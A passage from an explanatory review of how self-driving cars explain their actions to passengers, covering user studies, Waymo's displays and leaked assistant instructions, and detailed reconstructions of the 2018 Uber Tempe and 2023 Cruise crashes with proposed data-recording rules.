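Showing passengers what the car perceived improved their ratings of usability, trust, safety and awareness of their surroundings, without adding to their mental effort. The display gave no reasons for the car's actions, so passengers may care less about reasons than about signs that the car has detected the same things they have.

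The review mentioned above says this study shows that passengers prefer explanations in risky traffic to constant explanations. The study itself concludes more cautiously that the estimated risk could be used to decide when to explain, particularly when passengers have too much information.

The review also indicates that the study used a "wizard", an experimenter who secretly does what the machine appears to do, which in such studies usually means driving. The method suits research on how passengers feel, and *TimelyTale* cites an experiment that found no significant difference between passengers' reactions to a hidden driver and to real automation. But if a person was driving, the display could show only what the software had detected, since the software hadn't chosen the car's actions.

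For *TimelyTale*, some of the same researchers recorded when passengers on real roads wanted an explanation and what they wanted to know, including while they were busy with other things. They then trained a program to predict these moments. The most useful data were the car's motion and the passenger's bodily responses. This suggests that sharp braking is more likely than a busy street to make a passenger want an explanation.

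If so, many passengers start to wonder just after the car has acted, although explanations build more trust when given beforehand. When a driving system plans a manoeuvre early enough, it could use the planned motion to decide when to speak. For example, it could explain that it is about to brake hard before the passenger feels the braking.

The most detailed recent test is in *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), which put 41 people in the virtual passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. One version of the car's voice assistant spoke immediately at every event. The other, selective version spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, according to rules the researchers had set in advance. Everyone experienced both versions and rated each event from 1 to 7. In the table, the first figure is for the assistant that always spoke and the second is for the selective one.

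| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective assistant | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.7 → 4.5 | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Road works | Watching the road | Silent | 4.4 → 4.6 | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.1 → 6.1 | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.2 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
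| Blocked drop-off point | Watching video on phone | Waited | 4.1 → 5.0 | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching video on phone | Silent | 3.7 → 5.2 | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

The selective assistant said nothing in half of the cases, so it naturally interrupted people much less. Waiting worked well, because people found the delayed messages more appropriate and about as useful. However, both delayed messages were about the trip, so the study doesn't show whether passengers would accept a 20-second wait to hear why the car had braked.

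In the pedestrian scenario, silence made the assistant much less useful and no more appropriate. Some participants didn't want to hear about things they could see through the windscreen. Others felt that silence gave them no evidence that the car had noticed. One wanted to hear about important events because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too".

People's trust ratings were almost identical for the two versions, at 4.95 and 4.96. But people were rating their trust in the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent, so the ratings are weak evidence about trust in the driving. After all the rides with each version, people also rated their confidence in it, its reliability and its trustworthiness, and the difference could again have been due to chance. People who trusted self-driving cars more at the start rated the selective version much more favourably, with a correlation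 of 0.79 between initial trust and ratings of appropriateness. A car that sometimes stays silent may therefore suit people who already trust it but worry those who don't.

Oddly, people found the selective assistant slightly more interrupting when it announced the emergency vehicle, even though both versions gave the same message at the same moment. An assistant that rarely speaks may be more startling when it does, or the difference may be due to chance. All participants were between 19 and 30, which is a narrow age range. The study also tested each combination of activity and importance with only one event, so we can't tell, for example, whether people responded to the road works as they did because they were watching the road or because of the road works themselves.

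### Screen or speech?

A passenger who is reading won't see an explanation on a screen but can hear a spoken one without looking up. *TimelyTale* cites studies that support this. *Look Who's Talking Now* describes a 2017 study in which people rated a car higher on trust, usability and human likeness when it said aloud what it was going to do. But Hamid and colleagues cite research showing that voice systems in cars can measurably distract people.

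It is unclear how much effort passengers save when the assistant stays silent. Hamid and colleagues measured the pupils of passengers who were watching the road, since pupils can widen with mental effort or arousal. When the pedestrian crossed, pupils widened by 0.16 millimetres on average if the assistant stayed silent and shrank by 0.06 millimetres if it spoke. During the silence, passengers may have been working harder to judge whether the car had noticed the pedestrian, or just looking more closely at the scene. Pupils also respond to brightness.

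Some passengers can't use a screen. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision participants described trusting a driverless car as a continuation of the "faith" they already place in other people when they travel. This trust had limits, and the paper concludes that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to keeping it. For these passengers, an assistant shouldn't stay silent about a pedestrian just because she is visible through the windscreen, and highlighting her on a display doesn't help. The decision to speak therefore needs to take account of what the passenger can see.

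### Wrong explanations of good driving

Most of these studies assume that the explanation is correct. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when it isn't. In an online experiment, 232 people each watched nine simulated driving scenes three times. The car drove identically and correctly each time, but its spoken and written explanation changed. In one scene, the car slowed for a pedestrian, and people received these explanations in random order:

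- Correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, people gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control. The percentages in the last row are converted from the paper's rescaled averages.

| Response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
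|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

A wrong reason reduced comfort by over a point, even when the car named its action correctly. Mistakes about the action lowered ratings further. Satisfaction and confidence fell by nearly half a point more when the action the car named would have caused an accident than when the mistake was harmless.

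A wrong reason reduced comfort less in scenes people considered riskier, and more in scenes they considered harder to drive. These opposite effects should be interpreted cautiously, because scenes rated riskier also tended to be rated harder to drive (r = 0.69).

Passengers may have had good reason to lose confidence in the car's driving even though the driving hadn't changed, a result that surprised Kaufman and colleagues. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict her movements badly next time, even if it braked correctly this time. If the system that drove the car also produced the explanation, the mistake would be evidence about that system. If a separate captioning program made the mistake, the passenger would be losing confidence in a driving system that had identified the pedestrian correctly. Passengers usually can't tell which system made the mistake.

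The only wrong explanations the experiment tested were ones that people could see were wrong. The researchers made the videos and wrote the explanations, so "correct" meant that the words matched the scene. "A pedestrian is crossing" would count as correct if a pedestrian was crossing, even if the car had braked for a parked van. The drop in comfort therefore gives companies a reason to avoid implausible explanations, but not to avoid plausible ones that misstate why the car acted.

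People watched the same scene with all three explanations, which made the errors easier to notice than they would be on a single ride and may have affected the size of the drop. The experiment also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong reason is worse than none, as it was in the cooking-video experiment.

### Good explanations of bad driving

A fluent explanation could also make people trust a car that drives badly. To detect this, researchers need to measure trust in good and bad driving separately. Here are some invented figures for how many passengers would rely on two cars, one of which brakes too late for pedestrians:

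| | Good car | Late-braking car | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points |
| Explanation A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 30 points |
| Explanation B | 70% | 10% | 40% | 60 points |

Explanation A produces the most trust, but passengers are no better at telling the cars apart than without an explanation. Explanation B lowers average trust but makes it match how good each car is much more closely. Researchers who measured only average trust, or tested only the good car, would recommend A.

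Kaufman and colleagues' experiment can't settle this question because the car drove well in every scene they analysed. They excluded three other scenes because the car broke the speed limit, crossed the centre line or yielded improperly. People's responses to correct explanations of those mistakes would have provided a little evidence.

The other evidence is mixed. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which explanations produced little trust in a system that performed poorly, so explanations may not make up for obviously bad driving. They also cite work by Cabitza and colleagues, who found that non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. In the medicine-bottle experiment, people who saw the symbolic display trusted the robot more, even after watching it fail.

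An explanation is probably most dangerous when it leaves out a failure the passenger can't see. Suppose a car detects a woman on a crosswalk late and brakes late, but stops in time. A passenger who looks up from a phone to hear "I stopped for a pedestrian" may conclude that the car handled the situation well. The explanation is true, and even faithful to why the car stopped, but it omits the late detection, which should have lowered the passenger's trust.

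Passengers' trust also comes from sources other than explanations. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), robotaxi users based their trust partly on government oversight and on testing that began in limited areas with safety operators. Users with technical backgrounds were more confident because they understood what the system could and couldn't do. Their confidence may be better calibrated, although people who know a system's limits can still misjudge it.

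### What Waymo's passengers see and hear

Waymo has long shown its passengers what the car detects. Waymo (2019) described screens that show a simplified view of the car's surroundings and, when useful, a short message. For example, if the car stopped for longer than usual, the screen would display "yielding to pedestrians".

Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars* explains how the designers chose what stands out on the screen. Other vehicles appear as flat blue rectangles, while white spotlights highlight pedestrians. To reassure riders that the car has detected pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones, the screen shows them realistically. It also shows nearby buildings, but dims them because they matter less.

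This resembles the perception display that did well in the 2023 road study. The message "yielding to pedestrians" names a factor in the car's actions, and the passenger can compare it with the picture. A spotlight alone doesn't show that a pedestrian affected what the car did. Neither description specifies whether the message comes from the planner or from a separate program that interprets the scene.

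Passengers can also act on some information. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) describes warning riders who are getting out that a cyclist or another road user is approaching. A rider who sees the warning can wait before opening the door, so it is useful whether or not it makes them feel better about the car.

In December 2025, Jane Manchun Wong published instructions for an unreleased Waymo assistant, based on Google's Gemini model, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. The instructions, found in the code of Waymo's app, barred the assistant from explaining, confirming, denying or commenting on what the car was doing at that moment, or on any specific driving event. If a rider asked about a driving mistake, the assistant had to decline to discuss it and make a general statement about safety, such as the approved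 answer "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority."

Dataconomy's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (2025) reported the same ban, and The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* described how the instructions separate the assistant from the driving system. Both articles rely on Wong's discovery, so they don't confirm it independently. A Waymo spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the instructions, telling TechCrunch that the company was always trying out features and that some might never reach riders.

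The ban is defensible. An assistant that isn't connected to the driving system could only guess why the car had braked, and declining to answer is better than confidently giving a rationalisation.

The instructions for nervous riders are harder to defend. If someone said "That seems close", the assistant was to acknowledge the feeling, then reassure them that the car sees all around itself and is designed to keep a safe distance. Because the assistant would say this whether the car had left plenty of room or almost none, the reply might make riders more comfortable but can't help them judge how much to trust the car.

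Waymo has since announced the assistant. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), a July post about its new purpose-built vehicle, describes a test version that can adjust the temperature, answer general questions and request a stop. The assistant works independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. The post doesn't mention the earlier ban, but even if Waymo has lifted it, the assistant can't give an introspective explanation of the driving without that data.

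Waymo has also redesigned the screens. The new vehicle has three, and what they show depends on where people are sitting. A rider can also turn on Calm Mode, which dims the screen and shows minimal information about the trip. If the car then brakes hard, the rider can ask the assistant why, but it will have no record of the braking.

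## What could be established about a car's reasons after a crash?

A passenger who asks why a car braked gets only the car's answer. But after a serious crash, investigators can ask for the car's recordings, its design documents and time with the engineers who built it. Two investigations have published enough of this material to show, second by second, what a self-driving car detected, predicted and was meant to achieve.

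### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, the operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until about one second before it.

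The car's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned to that class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually assigned the goal of continuing along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

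This is what the car recorded as the woman crossed from left to right:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
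| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. This would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

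The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators it had added the delay because the software might detect hazards that weren't there and make the car swerve or brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, although no alarm sounded to alert her. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

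A full explanation of why the car didn't brake for the woman includes what the software perceived, the goal it assigned to her, and at least two decisions by Uber's engineers. For part of the time, the software classified her as a bicycle. That alone doesn't explain the failure to brake, because a self-driving car should brake for a bicycle too. The software also expected the bicycle to continue along the next lane. Because of the engineers' rule about discarding earlier positions, it expected this even though she had been crossing the road for three seconds. Explaining the last second also requires their rule about holding back the brakes.

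Another of those decisions, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

A rough calculation suggests that the earlier predictions mattered more than the one-second delay, during which the car had registered an emergency but didn't brake. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car by about 8 mph, to roughly 35 mph when it hit her, compared with the actual 39 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 46 metres away and could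 have stopped within the same limits in about 42 metres, if the brakes had responded immediately. But the software was then predicting that the bicycle would stay in the next lane.

The records also show that, as the car approached the woman, it was already slowing slightly because its route turned right at the next junction. Anyone who watched a video with the speed displayed might wrongly conclude that it was slowing for her.

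Investigators asked Uber how its later software changes would have affected the crash. By September 2018, the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and no longer held back the brakes. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through this version and reported that it classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before that time. Most explanations of driving don't include a counterfactual test like this on the real scene. But Uber ran the test itself. The new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

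### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash began with a human driver. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) made its report public with parts blacked out. (In its first briefings to regulators, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the dragging but never mentioned it, and connection problems may have kept some of them from seeing it.)

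Koopman (2024) combined the published timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The software predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph, as she crossed in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

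The prediction was correct, but she then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software's predictions for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. The car's goal of avoiding collisions covered only collisions involving itself.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car reached her, and sent the command to brake 0.05 seconds later. According to Exponent, the car braked because it had detected occupied space ahead, although anyone watching would say that it braked for a pedestrian.

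What happened after the impact is harder to understand from a video, because the car had stopped and then drove on. Exponent traced it through these steps:

1. The software detected a collision. To work out which part of the car had been hit, it used the position of the tracked object just before the impact.
2. The lidar sensors had a view of only one of the pedestrian's legs, which was bent up towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and inferred a side impact.
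3. For a side impact, the software chose a stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. For a frontal impact, it would have chosen an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of the lane had the wrong label on the car's map, so the software didn't accept this as a place to stop.
5. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off to find one, and reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

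"It was pulling over to get out of the way of traffic" would accurately state the car's goal, and most people would find it sensible, but it would leave out the mistake an engineer needed to fix. The goal led the car to drag her only because the software had wrongly inferred a side impact and placed her at the car's side. The wrong map label also contributed.

The software finally stopped the car because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, again not because it had detected a person. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Koopman notes that without this stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

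Exponent concluded that the software's failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian made no difference to what the car did after the impact, including the dragging, because the software responds to an unidentified small object just as it does to a pedestrian. The car's response depended on her position. Koopman argues that a car which has just lost track of an injured pedestrian a few feet away shouldn't move until a remote operator approves it. These views are compatible, since Exponent was explaining how the software reached its decision and Koopman was criticising what its designers allowed it to ignore.

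The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Cruise has called the impact unavoidable. Exponent is more cautious in its summary, but says the collision might have happened even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, 2.9 seconds earlier. Yet Exponent also calculated that the car would have missed her if it had sent the command to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent gives weight to what a reasonable human driver could have done, while Koopman judges the car by what was physically possible. Records of when the car braked can't settle which standard to use.

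Cruise later recalled the collision-detection software. According to the description NHTSA quotes, the software could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. This description identifies the component and the unwanted goal, but not why the software got this impact wrong, which Exponent's analysis explains.

### What the investigators had to work with

Both cars had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and recorded what passed between them. In Tempe, the Uber car's records included each classification, each predicted path and each planned action. So when the car recorded "bicycle, left lane", investigators had good evidence of the information its planner was using. Exponent spent several days at Cruise going through the equivalent data frame by frame.

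The investigators also needed information that wasn't in the recordings. The NTSB learned from Uber why the software withheld braking. Exponent used design documents and interviews with Cruise's engineers to understand how the software chose its response to a collision.

The records are much less informative about the modules that learned from data. They show that the Uber software changed its classification from vehicle to bicycle, but not what in the lidar data caused the change. We know that Cruise's prediction module forecast that the pedestrian would clear the lane, but because the module was a neural network, we don't know what led to that forecast.

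Investigators also depended on the companies for information. Uber supplied the data for Tempe and the playback that the NTSB used to build its timeline. Exponent cautions that it couldn't guarantee that what Cruise gave it was accurate or complete. Readers of the public version of Exponent's report can check even less, because Cruise blacked out many of the technical details.

### What do the rules require?

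In June 2026, the UN adopted international rules for automated driving. Vehicles must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight, and manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The main text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

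A UN working group has also agreed on a definition of "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). This suggests that some recorders will have to store part of what a car perceived, as well as its speed and braking.

The length of the recording matters too. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. If the impact had been the trigger, the recording would have covered the whole Tempe sequence from the first detection. In San Francisco, it would have started almost a second after the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk and, unless a later event had triggered another recording, ended 1.8 seconds before the car finally stopped. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the drafters changed the recording requirements again before adoption, so the final rule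 may differ from the proposal.

In the US, companies must report certain crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in effect since June 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026), the order applies if the driving system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash had a serious result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag going off. NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that may reveal a safety defect.

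The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. The Act leaves later regulations to set much of the detail about what companies must record and share.

As these sources describe them, the UN and US rules call for data and notice of crashes, but not for a statement of why the system acted as it did. That seems the right priority, because a company required to give a reason could write a plausible one after the fact, and nobody could check it without the data. With good enough data, investigators can work out the reason themselves, as they did in Tempe.

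### Logs for a network that drives

A rule about recording detected objects suits a car that chooses its path using a list of those objects. An end-to-end model may not produce such a list, and if it does, the list may not show what influenced the trajectory.

Investigators would need to test whether the reasoning text from a vision-language-action model (VLA) influenced the car's trajectory before treating it as the reason for the car's actions, however useful the text looks. Suppose the Tempe car had used a VLA, and its last reasoning text before the crash was "Bicycle in the left lane, keep speed." Uber's records contain a similar entry, but that entry came from the data that the planner used. The VLA's text might have had little influence on its trajectory.

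To run such tests, they would need to be able to replay the model's decision exactly. The car would have to store at least:

- everything the network received, including the images from every camera it used, the car's recent motion and the route instruction
- the exact version of the network, and any random numbers that it used to generate the trajectory
- the full reasoning text, with times, and every trajectory the network considered, with any scores
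- anything that changed the trajectory afterwards, such as a safety check or a remote operator's command, and how the car then steered and braked.

Investigators would first need to check whether the replay produces the original trajectory. If it doesn't, anything they learn from it may be true only of the replay. Heavily compressed images could cause a mismatch, so a recorder designed to show people what happened might not store enough detail to rerun the network accurately.

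Investigators could then change one thing at a time and check whether the planned trajectory changes. They could erase the bicycle but leave the woman, erase both, or replace "bicycle" with "pedestrian" in the reasoning text. They would have to repeat each test with different random numbers to separate the effect of the edit from chance. This works for a single decision. Once the model brakes in an edited test, the next recorded image no longer shows what the car's cameras would have captured, so investigators would need a simulator to follow the car any further.

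Investigators could identify Uber's rule about discarding earlier positions because engineers had written it. An equivalent rule would be harder to find in a network, which might have learned from its training data to treat anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist who will stay in their lane. To discover this, investigators would need to test the network on many scenes of people pushing bicycles across roads. They would also need the training data, to check whether it included any such scenes.
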